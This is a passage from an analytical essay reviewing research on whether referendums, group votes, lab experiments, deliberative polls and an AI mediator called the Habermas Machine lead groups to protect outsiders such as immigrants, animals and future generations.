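Hainmueller and Hangartner favour legal accountability as the explanation. Swiss law allows a municipality to reject an applicant for poor language skills, for example, but not for their origin or religion. Voters could ignore this rule because they didn't have to give reasons. Councillors had to explain each rejection publicly, and a court could overturn it. Even if the typical councillor was as prejudiced as the typical voter, councillors would have found it harder to act on that prejudice.

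Several findings support this. Earlier research on the secret ballots found that applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from northern and western Europe, while language skills made almost no difference. These applicants gained most from the switch. The switch had a large effect where the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party was strong and an effect close to zero where it was weak. Of the 37 municipal officials who discussed possible reasons in interviews, 25 said the duty to justify a rejection played a major role.

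The main rival explanation is that politicians are more tolerant than voters. Hainmueller and Hangartner reply that elected councillors should roughly share their voters' views. They add that if councillors were more tolerant by a constant amount, the switch should have helped all groups about equally. I think this second argument is weaker than they suggest, because where voters already approved nearly everyone, very tolerant councillors could not have approved many more.

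Appeals offer a sharper test. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, councils approved more applicants in the year after successful appeals, as one would expect if they were worried about the courts. There was no clear effect under direct voting, but that comparison rests on only 35 municipalities, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on councils. Legal accountability is still the best explanation of the whole pattern, though greater tolerance among politicians may have contributed.

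The study is weaker evidence about pooling in general. Councils also decide by majority vote, so it compares two ways of pooling values rather than pooling with no pooling. The switch also changed both who voted and what they had to do to reject someone. The wider result did not come from the pooled values alone, because it relied on a ban on discrimination that local voters could not remove. An egg co-operative might write similar fixed protections into its founding rules. A court can enforce such protections only if somebody can bring a case, which is much harder to do on behalf of a hen than as a rejected applicant.

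The councillors' motives matter too. A councillor who approves a Turkish applicant only to avoid losing in court protects the applicant without feeling any concern for them, so any concern behind the decision is expressed in the law.

Hainmueller and Hangartner doubt that Switzerland is a special case, since surveys show less hostility to immigrants there than in most other countries surveyed. They also expect voters to be kinder to an individual they have read about than to a whole group, so referendums on policies towards immigrants could be even harsher. But they recommend repeating the study elsewhere before drawing general conclusions about direct democracy.

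### Votes on animals

No comparable experiment exists for animals, but voters have decided several proposals directly.

| Place and date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2018 | Ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in less than a minimum space | Passed, with just over 60% in favour |
| Basel-Stadt, February 2022 | Give non-human primates a constitutional right to life and to physical and mental integrity | Failed, with about 75% against |
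| Switzerland, September 2022 | End factory farming within 25 years and apply the same standards to imports | Failed, with about 63% against |
| Denver, November 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | Failed, with about 64% against |
| Sonoma County, California, November 2024 | Ban large livestock farms | Failed, with about 85% against |

Each result indicates only whether the median voter thought the proposal was worth its cost. California's Proposition 12 required cage-free housing for hens by 2022 and at least 24 square feet for each breeding pig. According to the official analysis, food prices were likely to rise and enforcement would cost up to $10 million a year. Enforcement would therefore cost each voter little, so even weak concern could justify a "yes", as in the model by Vukina and colleagues. A few animal-protection groups opposed the measure for not going far enough, so some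 "no" votes came from people who wanted stronger protections.

The Swiss factory-farming initiative would have gone further, requiring farms to meet at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the country's main organic label. The government recommended rejecting it and warned of higher food prices and conflicts with trade agreements. Voters rejected it, but Switzerland had banned battery cages decades earlier, so the median voter was refusing to go beyond rules that were already more protective than California's. The defeat therefore does not mean that the Swiss care less about hens than Californians do.

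Cost is a weaker explanation for the Basel-Stadt vote. The proposed primate rights would have directly bound only the canton's public bodies, which kept no primates, and the city's zoo is private. Three-quarters of voters still rejected them. Some may have worried about later effects on medical research in a city with a large pharmaceutical industry, or about how far such rights would eventually extend. Yet seven months later Basel-Stadt was the only canton to support the factory-farming initiative, with about 55% in favour. The two votes had different turnouts and raised different issues, but together they suggest that a majority can give animals' suffering considerable weight and still refuse to protect them with rights.

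The American votes in 2024 suggest that results also depend on who bears the economic cost. Voters rejected a Denver proposal that would have closed a slaughterhouse whose workers lived nearby, and a Sonoma proposal that threatened local farms. On the same day, Berkeley voters approved a ban on factory farms in a city that had none. California's earlier Proposition 12 had spread some of its costs thinly among shoppers and placed many of the others on people outside the state. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns or give up the Californian market had no vote. Like the pigs, these farmers were outsiders, and a decision that gave more weight to pigs imposed costs on them without their consent.

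## Laboratory experiments on group decisions

Researchers can rarely tell from real referendums how the voting rule affects the outcome, because the proposals, voters and costs all differ from one vote to the next. In a laboratory, they can give similar people the same choice and change only how the group decides. In some of these experiments, groups protect outsiders better than people acting separately do, and in others much worse. Much of the difference comes from how many people must reject the harmful option to keep the outsiders safe.

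### Leaving something for the next group

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, designed a game about future generations. Five people share a pool of 100 units, which are worth money, and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for another group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80% chance that another will follow. The later players are outsiders, since they have no say in what the first group takes and no way to reward or punish it.

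A purely selfish player would take 20. Hauser and colleagues called anyone who took no more than the fair share of 10 a cooperator, and everyone else a defector. When people chose separately, 68% of them cooperated. Yet of the 18 pools that had a second group waiting, only 4 were full when that group's turn came. Two were full for the third group and none for the fourth.

In another version, each of the five players proposed an amount, and each took the median of the proposals. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

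Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose cooperators take exactly 10 units and defectors take 20. When people choose separately, a single defector brings the total to 60 and destroys the pool, so it survives only if all five players cooperate. If each has a 68% chance of cooperating, the pool survives about 15% of the time. Under the median vote, it survives if at least three players cooperate, which happens about 81% of the time.

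The vote also changed what people chose, with the share of cooperators rising from 68% to 88%. At that share, a group of five has an almost 99% chance of a cooperative majority. Some people will hold back for others only if those around them do the same. When everyone chooses separately, they risk taking 10 units while a neighbour takes 20 and ruins the pool anyway. A binding vote removes that risk because all five take the same amount.

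This second effect matters a great deal over many generations. If a pool's chance of surviving each generation rises from 81% to almost 99%, its chance of surviving 15 generations rises from about 4% to about 81%.

The vote also has to bind everyone. Hauser and colleagues tried a version in which three of the five players voted and each took the median of their proposals, while the other two took whatever they liked without knowing the result. They then simulated 10,000 pools by drawing at random from players' decisions. After 15 generations, 1.5% of pools survived under the partial vote and 84% under the full one. Those figures imply average survival rates of about 76% and 99% per generation, so most pools survived any given generation even under the partial vote. But because a lost pool never comes back, a moderate risk in every generation makes eventual loss almost certain. Hauser and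 colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that bound only some countries.

The vote still worked fairly well when protecting the next group cost more. Each 10-unit cut in the limit, from 50 to 40 and then to 30, lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. Making later groups less likely to exist had a smaller effect. In every version, full voting did much better than separate choices had in the original game.

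These results compare a vote with five people acting separately. The comparison would be different if one player, picked at random, set the amount for all five. If 68% of players were cooperators, the pool would survive 68% of the time with a single player deciding and 81% of the time under a median vote. If only 40% were cooperators, it would survive 40% of the time with a single player deciding and 32% of the time under a vote. A median vote makes the choice most people already favor more likely to prevail. Voting saved the pools because most players were already willing to leave something behind, whether out of concern for the next group or a habit of taking a fair share.

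### An uncertain limit

The players in that game knew exactly how much they could safely take, but people deciding how many fish to catch or how much carbon to emit usually don't. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) describes a similar game played by 415 online workers. The limit was 40 units, or 8 per person. Some groups knew this, while others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. The table gives the percentage of groups that left the pool able to refill.

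| | Known limit | Uncertain limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate choices | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Median vote | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Each version began with only ten pools, so the small differences between the columns mean little, but the differences between the rows are far too large to be due to chance.

Although group members knew the limit might be 30, it was always 40, so a group that took 40 kept its pool. The experiment therefore shows that voters remained fairly restrained when they were unsure of the limit, but it does not show that they left enough for the worst case.

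Balmford and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of counting votes from the effect of voting on people's behaviour. They took the amounts people chose without a vote and calculated what would have happened if the median had applied to everyone. In simulations with a known limit, the survival rate was 19% with separate choices, 33% when the researchers applied the median rule to those choices, and 90% when people knew they were voting, so most of the improvement came from people choosing differently. With an uncertain limit, the figures were 8%, 56% and 78%, so most of the improvement came from the rule. Both mechanisms seem real, but a small change to the game can alter their relative importance.

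Other democratic arrangements may not work as well. Balmford and colleagues cite an earlier study in which cooperation fell when elected representatives decided on behalf of their voters.

### Killing mice for money

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, gave 252 participants, mostly students, a real choice. They could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or refuse the money and let it live for about two years in comfortable conditions. Before choosing, they watched a video of the gas killing four mice.

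About half the participants each decided alone about one mouse. The rest decided in groups of eight, without talking, about eight mice. Anyone in a group who chose the money received €10 whatever the others did, but all eight mice died if even one person chose it.

Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% chose the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Deaths increased much more, from 46% of the mice when people decided alone to 100% in all 16 groups.

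The rule alone could have produced almost all of those extra deaths. If group members had chosen as people did alone, each would have refused the money 54% of the time, and all eight would have refused less than 1% of the time, so almost all the mice in the groups would still have died. The rise from 46% to 59% in the share of people who took the money suggests that being in a group also affected their choices.

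The mice were surplus animals from research laboratories, which would otherwise have gassed all of them, so the experiment saved lives. Participants learned this only after they had chosen.

Falk and colleagues explain the change in behaviour by people's beliefs about whether their choice would matter. Suppose someone considers the death of eight mice as bad as losing €40. Deciding alone, that person would refuse €10 to kill them. In a group, the person might think there is only a 10% chance that the other seven will all refuse. Refusing then has a 10% chance of saving the mice, which is worth €4 to them, so they take the €10.

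Participants' estimates fit this account. Those who thought it less likely that the other seven would all refuse took the money more often (a correlation of −0.54). But about 18% of those who felt certain they could make no difference refused the money, which suggests that a minority follow a rule against killing regardless of what others do.

The researchers estimated from these choices and beliefs that only about 9% of participants would take €10 to kill eight mice if the decision were theirs alone. This figure comes from a model, not a direct test. If it is roughly right, the mice died even though most people in most groups would have preferred them to live.

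### The charity version

A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or give the charity €15. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 if all eight chose to give and nothing otherwise. Of the participants who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. None of the 15 groups made a donation.

The participants then unexpectedly had to choose again. The share who kept the money rose to about 71% in groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. Group members seem to have learned from the failed donation that their own choice not to take the money made little difference.

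In another version, 240 people in groups of eight chose one after another and could see what earlier members had done. About 95% kept their money if somebody before them had already destroyed the donation, compared with about 32% if it was still intact. The people who went first behaved much like people deciding alone: 43% kept the money, rising to 77% in the second round. Only 2 of the 30 groups preserved their donation in either round.

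These patterns are strong evidence that people respond to whether they can make a difference, but weaker evidence about whether they feel responsible, because Falk and colleagues asked participants to estimate probabilities and did not ask about guilt. Participants might also have adjusted their estimates afterwards to excuse what they had done, but 87 people who only read the charity instructions, and so had nothing to excuse, gave similar estimates.

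The estimates were also far too optimistic. In the first round of the charity experiment, the actual chance that seven other people would all give was about 0.2%. If people had judged their influence correctly, even more of them might have kept the money.

### Why an ordinary vote is different

In the mouse experiment, each group member could collect €10 whatever the others chose, and only the harm depended on the others' choices. This differs from ordinary voting, so the experiment does not show that people behave worse whenever they share a decision.

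In a majority vote, both the money and the harm depend on the result. Let p be the chance that one person's vote decides the result, m the value of the money to that person, and c how bad they would consider the harm.

- In the mouse groups, choosing the money brings a certain gain of m and an expected moral cost of p × c. If p is small, the money looks attractive even to someone who cares a lot about mice.
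- In a vote, choosing the money changes the expected outcome by p × (m − c). A small p shrinks the gain and the cost together, so it does not affect which option is better.

A person who would refuse €10 to kill eight mice when deciding alone should therefore also vote against killing them. Falk and colleagues did not run a binding majority vote, but if their estimate of 9% is right, one would have saved the mice in nearly every group.

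This calculation leaves out feelings. Someone who would feel guilty about taking money from a charity alone might feel less guilty doing it as one voter among many. But voting could also make people more generous, because a single vote rarely changes what the voter receives, so people can vote on principle without expecting to give up much money.

In *Voting and (im)moral behavior*, Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (2022) tested whether voting makes people more selfish. They randomly assigned 1,983 participants across three experiments to decide, either alone or in a referendum, whether to take money from a charity. They found no evidence that voting made people behave less morally. This counts against the idea that sharing a decision is enough to make people selfish, but it doesn't rule out a small effect or an effect in larger electorates.

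### Generosity in teams

Studies of small teams are less encouraging. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), briefly reviews this research. People tend to be less generous in groups than alone, and Bornstein and Yaniv (1998) and El Zein and colleagues (2020) found that people broke fairness norms more often in groups of three. Other studies found that people lied more in groups, especially when members could communicate. Participants in one of these studies explained their dishonesty by talking about feeling less responsible rather than about helping their teammates.

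This seems to conflict with the pool game, where voting made people more generous. The results probably differ because the comparisons do. In the pool game, people who chose separately had to worry that someone else would take too much, and voting removed that worry. A person who divides money alone has no such worry for a team to remove, but joining a team can let them share the blame with others.

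A team's decisions can look less fair by one standard while showing more concern for the vulnerable. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people divided limited resources together after a discussion. The resulting shares were less equal but did more for whoever was worst off.

### Harming one person to save more

In another set of experiments, participants have no money at stake and judge stories in which someone breaks a moral rule to produce a better overall result, for example by killing one person to save several. Psychologists call approval of such choices utilitarian, after the moral theory that we should maximise total well-being.

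Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, found that groups approve of these choices more than individuals do. The account in Keshmirian's thesis covers two experiments with 143 people, mostly in groups of four or five. The procedure had three stages:

1. Each participant privately rated how acceptable the character's choice was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally).
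2. The group discussed a story for a few minutes and agreed on a rating.
3. Each participant privately rated the stories again.

Not all the stories involved killing. In one, a character lies to raise money for people in need. In another, someone says nothing about the infidelity of a friend's partner to avoid spoiling a happy relationship.

In both experiments, the groups' ratings were slightly higher than the first private ratings, but the private ratings before and after the discussion did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, which took place online, the average rose from 3.87 in private to 4.11 in groups, then fell to 4.01 in private. That fall was not statistically significant, so this experiment leaves some doubt about whether people returned to their earlier views.

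The thesis suggests that groups accept more harm because being with others reduces the stress of breaking a rule. Participants reported less anxiety after the group stage than after the first private stage. But they reported even less after the final private stage, so if lower stress explained the effect, they should have accepted the most harm in that stage. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so their anxiety may have fallen because they got used to the task.

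Discussion may instead have made the participants more tolerant of any answer. The ratings can't rule this out, because participants rated only the choice to break the rule, not the choice to keep it. *Compromising on Moral Issues*, a 2025 conference abstract by Germar, reports two studies that could detect such an effect. Participants rated how acceptable and how morally required each option was in ten dilemmas. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than individuals had. Germar interprets this as agreement on the lowest common denominator, and as evidence against a utilitarian shift.

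This kind of agreement could weaken protections without anyone arguing against them. If half of a committee thinks it must never experiment on dogs and the other half thinks it must do so when lives are at stake, they might agree that such experiments are permissible but not required, and the dogs would lose the protection of a firm prohibition. Germar also found that private judgments changed after the group stage, which they did not in Keshmirian's experiments.

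Other studies found groups moving in the opposite direction:

- *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, a study of what its subtitle calls an interdependent culture, reports that utilitarian judgments fell from 52.9% when people answered intuitively to 43.7% after they had thought about it and 37.0% after group discussion. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* thus found less support for sacrifice at each step.
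- *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* reports that adults chose to do nothing more often in groups than alone. Adolescents chose similarly in both settings.

The shift therefore does not occur in all human groups, although Keshmirian and colleagues later found a similar shift in groups of AI models. Culture, age, the stories and the wording of the question could all affect the direction of the shift.

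### More weight but less protection

Groups may become more willing to sacrifice someone without caring less about the victim. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* considers three possible reasons for the greater willingness: groups might care more about consequences, care less about moral rules, or be less reluctant to act. Groups responded more strongly to consequences than individuals did, but did not differ from them in sensitivity to moral rules or reluctance to act.

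Giving everyone's life more weight can leave a person less safe, as an invented example shows. Suppose that killing one person would save five. Someone gives each of the six lives a weight of 1 and adds a fixed objection of 5 to killing anyone. Saving the five counts 5 in favor of the killing, and the victim's life and the objection together count 1 + 5 = 6 against it, so this person refuses. Suppose instead that a group gives each life a weight of 2 and keeps the same objection. The totals are then 10 in favor and 2 + 5 = 7 against, so the group agrees to the killing, even though it gives the victim's life more weight than the individual did.

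Making the weights more equal can have the same effect. Suppose the one person is a friend whose life has a weight of 6, while each of the five strangers has a weight of 2. Killing the friend counts as 11 and saving the strangers counts as 10, so the friend is not killed. If the group gives the friend the same weight as everyone else, it accepts killing the friend to save the strangers.

But approval of sacrifice does not by itself show that weights have become larger or more equal. A person can be willing to harm some people for the benefit of others without having much impartial concern for everyone's welfare. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a psychological questionnaire, measures the two separately.

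A stronger focus on consequences could help or hurt outsiders. It favours a large population of fish when protecting them would cost a few people a little money, but it works against ten dogs whose deaths would help to save a hundred.

### Who pays and who must agree

The experiments with real costs differ in two ways that matter more than whether a group was involved.

| Decision | Who gives up money to protect the outsiders | How many must choose to protect them |
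|---|---|---|
| Pool game, separate choices | Only those who hold back | Usually all five |
| Pool game, binding vote | All five equally | Three of five |
| Mouse, deciding alone | The person deciding | One |
| Mice, groups of eight | Only those who refuse the money | All eight |

When people choose separately in the pool game, and in the mouse groups, someone who acts to protect the outsiders gives up money and usually achieves nothing. Under a binding vote, supporters pay no more than anyone else, and a few dissenters can't undo the majority's choice. The pool experiments therefore don't show how well a vote would work if only its supporters had to pay.

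As with any unanimity rule, the result depended on the default, and here the groups' mice died unless all eight members refused the money. If the mice had instead died only when all eight accepted it, and people had chosen as they did alone, about 99.8% of the groups' mice would have been saved. Some people might then have taken the money in the hope that someone else would refuse it, but one refusal would have been enough to save a group's mice.

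Responsibility is harder to compare because the studies measured different things. Falk and colleagues measured beliefs about being decisive, and Keshmirian's second experiment measured anxiety, neither of which is the same as feeling responsible. A person can feel guilty about a death they could not have prevented, or feel no guilt about one they caused. To isolate the effect of feeling responsible, an experiment would have to change only that feeling and keep the payments and each person's influence the same.

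## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Most groups in those experiments talked for a few minutes or not at all before they decided. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, give its members balanced information and usually a day or two to discuss it, and then ask the same questions again. Unlike a referendum, which records only the views voters hold on the day, this measures whether people's views change.

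The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, and eight electricity companies serving Texas used it between 1996 and 1998. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, describe how it worked:

1. Interviewers telephoned a random sample, asked for people's views, and invited them to the event, with $150 to $200 for those who came and finished it.
2. A committee of consumers, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users wrote briefing materials that every member accepted as balanced.
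3. The organisers divided participants at random into groups of 12 to 20, each with a trained moderator.
4. The groups discussed the issues and put questions to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
5. Participants filled in the same questionnaire again.

Nobody asked the participants to reach an agreement. A citizens' assembly also brings together randomly chosen people and gives them information, but it usually runs longer and ends with members voting on joint recommendations.

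### Paying more for electricity

Texas regulators required electric companies to consider customers' preferences when planning how to generate power. In *Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?*, Wang, Fishkin and Luskin (2020) used the resulting polls to test Tocqueville and Mill's idea that discussion makes citizens more willing to support policies that help the community but require some personal sacrifice. In random samples from seven service areas, participants became more willing to pay for renewable energy, conservation, and making sure that everyone's basic needs were met.

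Some changes were large. Across all eight polls, the share willing to pay extra for wind or solar power rose from 52% to 84%, according to Luskin and colleagues, though many offered only a little. The environmental group EDF reports that in Houston, the median amount people were willing to pay each month rose from nothing to $6.50 for renewable energy and $3 for energy efficiency.

In the first three polls, people also rated the importance of various goals from 0 to 10. The table shows average ratings before and after the event.

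| Goal | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain environmental quality | 8.45 → 8.71 | 8.42 → 8.19 | 8.55 → 8.50 |
| Reduce pollution even if it is expensive | 6.90 → 7.98 | 6.74 → 7.49 | 6.98 → 7.71 |
| Meet everyone's basic needs | 8.50 → 8.46 | 8.73 → 8.91 | 8.85 → 8.80 |
| Meet basic needs even if it is expensive | 6.31 → 6.98 | 6.77 → 7.62 | 6.79 → 7.49 |
| Use the cheapest fuel | 8.66 → 7.58 | 8.69 → 7.31 | 8.61 → 7.24 |
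| Preserve fuels for the future | 8.57 → 8.17 | 8.43 → 7.77 | 8.57 → 7.99 |

Before the discussions, people rated a clean environment and basic needs very highly when the question mentioned no cost, and those ratings hardly changed afterward. When the question mentioned a cost, the ratings rose after the discussions. So the discussions seem to have changed what people would give up for these goals more than how much they valued them.

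This need not mean they became more generous. Luskin and colleagues suspect that many participants learned how little the benefits would cost, perhaps a couple of dollars a month. Someone who refuses to pay $20 for clean power and then agrees to pay $2 may care no more than before. That explanation works less well for the questions where participants had to assume a high cost.

The results are also less clear for outsiders than for the community. Poorer customers gained support, but they belonged to the population that the polls sampled. Cleaner air benefits the people paying for it as well as those born later. The one goal in the table that is explicitly about the future lost support in all three places. After participants heard about the cost and reliability of renewable energy at the time, fewer also made it their top priority, although more wanted it included in the energy mix.

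The companies acted on the results. Luskin and colleagues credit the polls with large investments in West Texas wind power. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* also points to unusual cooperation between the Republican governor, George W. Bush, and Democratic leaders in the state senate, so public opinion was probably not the only cause.

### Whether the discussion caused the change

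The choice of volunteers, experts or briefing materials could have influenced the results. Only about 8% of the people whom the Texas interviewers tried to reach attended. Attendees and interviewees who stayed at home gave significantly different answers to 6% of the policy questions and 7% of the questions about willingness to pay, where chance alone would produce about 5%. The volunteers therefore started with fairly typical opinions, but they may still have been unusually willing to change them.

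A single persuasive expert is an unlikely explanation. The eight polls used 231 experts, of whom 141 appeared only once and none appeared every time. In the first three polls, which asked very similar questions, no answer moved significantly in opposite directions in different places. But changing the experts would not remove a bias that all the polls shared, and similar committees wrote the briefing materials each time. The Texas polls also had no control group.

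An experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, addressed part of this problem. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues studied a deliberative poll on two local issues, expanding an airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half started with the airport. Everyone had volunteered and turned up, but midway through only half had discussed each issue, so each half could serve as a control group for the other. Discussion had a large effect on views about revenue sharing and only a slight one on views about the airport, which had already been a prominent local controversy.

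This is good evidence that the formal discussions can change minds, at least on issues people haven't thought much about. It doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of social pressure. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on empathy and common interest* summarises laboratory research in which talking face to face made people more cooperative, possibly because they started to identify with the group or wanted to conform. Confidential questionnaires should weaken the pressure to conform, but they may not stop people identifying with the group, which could make them kinder to other participants without helping outsiders.

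### Which values gain support

*Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) examined 65 survey statements on which participants' views had changed significantly in deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how strongly each statement expressed certain values. The researchers then checked whether statements that expressed a value more strongly had gained more support.

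| Value | Correlation with change in support |
|---|---|
| Cosmopolitan (seeing issues across national borders) | 0.21 |
| Egalitarian | 0.17 |
| Collectivist | 0.11 |
| Liberal rather than conservative | 0.02 |
| Sustainability (the welfare of future generations) | −0.13 |

This study is thin evidence that deliberation makes people more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist, though reviews often cite it as showing this. Only the cosmopolitan result was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and with five values tested, there was a fair chance that one would be significant by luck. The reported p-value for the collectivist result is 0.09, but a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements should give about 0.19, so that result is probably even weaker than it looks. The sample also left out every statement on which views had not changed significantly. Gastil and colleagues present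 the study mainly as a demonstration of a method.

The correlations were much higher for the 25 statements about facts, at 0.43 for cosmopolitan statements and 0.53 for collectivist ones. One of the factual statements was that free trade creates jobs because "we can sell more goods abroad". A person who comes to believe this has a more international outlook, but not necessarily more concern for foreigners. Concern for future people, which the sustainability scale comes closest to measuring, did not detectably increase.

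If discussion does change participants' values, they arguably no longer represent the public they came from, as Involve notes. A government that follows their advice may protect outsiders more than most voters would like, and the voters could later reverse those protections.

### Do groups just follow the majority?

People in a discussion might drift towards whatever most of the group, or its most confident members, already think. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues tested for three such effects in 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants. They examined 2,601 group-issue pairs, each consisting of one small group's views on one issue, scored from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as neutral. Let m₁ and s₁ be the mean and standard deviation of a group's views before the discussion, and m₂ and s₂ the same measures after it.

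- Homogenisation means that views become more alike. Its size is s₁ − s₂.
- Polarisation means that the average moves further towards the side where it started. Its size is m₂ − m₁ if the group started above 0.5, and m₁ − m₂ if it started below.
- Domination means that the average moves in the direction of the group's socially advantaged members. Its size is m₂ − m₁ if they started above the group's average, and m₁ − m₂ if they started below.

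The advantaged members were men, people with more education, people with higher incomes, or people with all three advantages, depending on the test.

| Effect | Share of pairs that showed it | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

All three effects were tiny on average, and groups moved away from the nearer extreme slightly more often than towards it. The effects were this small even though the average participant moved by about 0.2, nearly the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" on a five-point scale.

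Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing arguments. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support, because nobody can observe the views people would hold with unlimited information and time to think. But the study is strong evidence against the idea that structured discussion always ends in herding.

A group that becomes more moderate may end up supporting outsiders more or less than before. Suppose five people rate a law protecting hens at 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means strong support. After a discussion, they rate it at 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The average has moved from 0.6 to 0.5, the middle of the scale, so by this measure the group has become more moderate, but support for the law has fallen. If the average had moved from 0.4 to 0.5 instead, the group would have moderated by the same amount and support would have risen.

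### Discussion among like-minded people

Discussion can push people to extremes when everyone starts on the same side. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives from Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss several topics, including whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. The liberal groups came to support the treaty more strongly, the conservative groups came to oppose it more strongly, and members' views within each group became more alike. If support for a treaty reflects concern for foreigners and future people, discussion widened that concern in the Boulder groups and narrowed it in the Colorado Springs groups.

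*Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015) describes a Finnish experiment on immigration in which like-minded groups did not polarise, unlike those in Colorado. The researchers sorted volunteers into supporters and opponents of immigration, then assigned them at random to mixed or like-minded groups. All the groups had briefing materials, moderators and rules about listening to others, which the Colorado groups lacked. Opponents in the like-minded groups became more accepting of immigration.

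The structure of the discussion probably explains much of the difference. In a later Finnish experiment by Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), like-minded groups became more extreme when they talked freely, but not when they had a moderator and rules. Deliberative polls have both, and they mix people with different views. Luskin and colleagues add that the polls involve no joint decision and discourage shows of hands, so members have less reason to side with an emerging majority. Citizens' assemblies do involve joint decisions, so the reassuring results from deliberative polls may not apply to them.

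### Speaking for future people and animals

In all these discussions, outsiders depended on someone choosing to mention them. Some researchers have instead assigned a participant to represent people not yet born. In *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues, 2017), groups of three chose between two options, one of which paid them more but reduced what later groups could earn. The option that spared later groups was chosen by 28% of ordinary groups, compared with 60% of groups in which one member spoke for future generations.

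The proxies' own votes could explain nearly all of this result, though they may also have persuaded people. The groups decided by talking and not by formal vote, but a rough model can treat each decision as a majority vote in which each ordinary member has a 35% chance of favouring the sustainable option. At least two of three ordinary members will then favour it about 28% of the time. If one of the three is a proxy who always favours it, at least one of the other two has to agree, which happens about 58% of the time.

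Saijo and others have also tried the idea in real planning. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, some residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others spoke as if they lived there in 2060. The two sides then negotiated a shared plan, and many of its measures came from the 2060 groups. These residents were imagining their own town a few decades ahead, which is far easier than imagining people in another country several centuries from now.

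Citizens' assemblies have mostly considered animals as part of a wider subject. The German parliament's first citizens' assembly, which had about 160 members and reported on food policy in early 2024, made free lunches for children its top priority. It also recommended compulsory labels with information on animal welfare and a levy on animal products to pay for better conditions on farms. Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, which reported in 2023, went further and recommended recognising the rights of nature in the constitution. That would protect species and ecosystems, though not necessarily individual animals.

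These proposals show that randomly chosen citizens will sometimes back costly protections for animals and nature. They are weak evidence that discussion widened anyone's concern, because members might have supported the measures beforehand. Recommending a levy is also easier than voting for a law that imposes one. A deliberative poll on cages or slaughter, with a control group, would be far more informative.

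### The Habermas Machine

Human moderators can manage only small groups, so researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public reasoning. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the machine with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, and never spoke to one another directly.

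1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice election among these predicted rankings selected the best ones.
4. The participants ranked the selected statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
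5. The machine produced revised statements in the same way, and the participants ranked those too.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over mediators who were not professionals, and neither side could revise its statement after criticism.

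The treatment of minorities is more relevant to outsiders. Tessler and colleagues measured where each statement fell between the minority's position, at 0, and the majority's, at 1, so a statement at 0.71 gave the minority a weight of 0.29. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. That weight rose to 0.36 after the round of criticism. Participants preferred the revised statements to the originals about two-thirds of the time, so giving minorities more weight did not make the statements less popular.

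Yet people's own opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. According to Tessler and colleagues, the majority side grew in about 30% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority side grew in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share with every member on the same side of the issue rose from 23% to 39%. A minority could therefore win better wording and still lose supporters. Groups whose members read each other's opinions without a mediator did not become more united.

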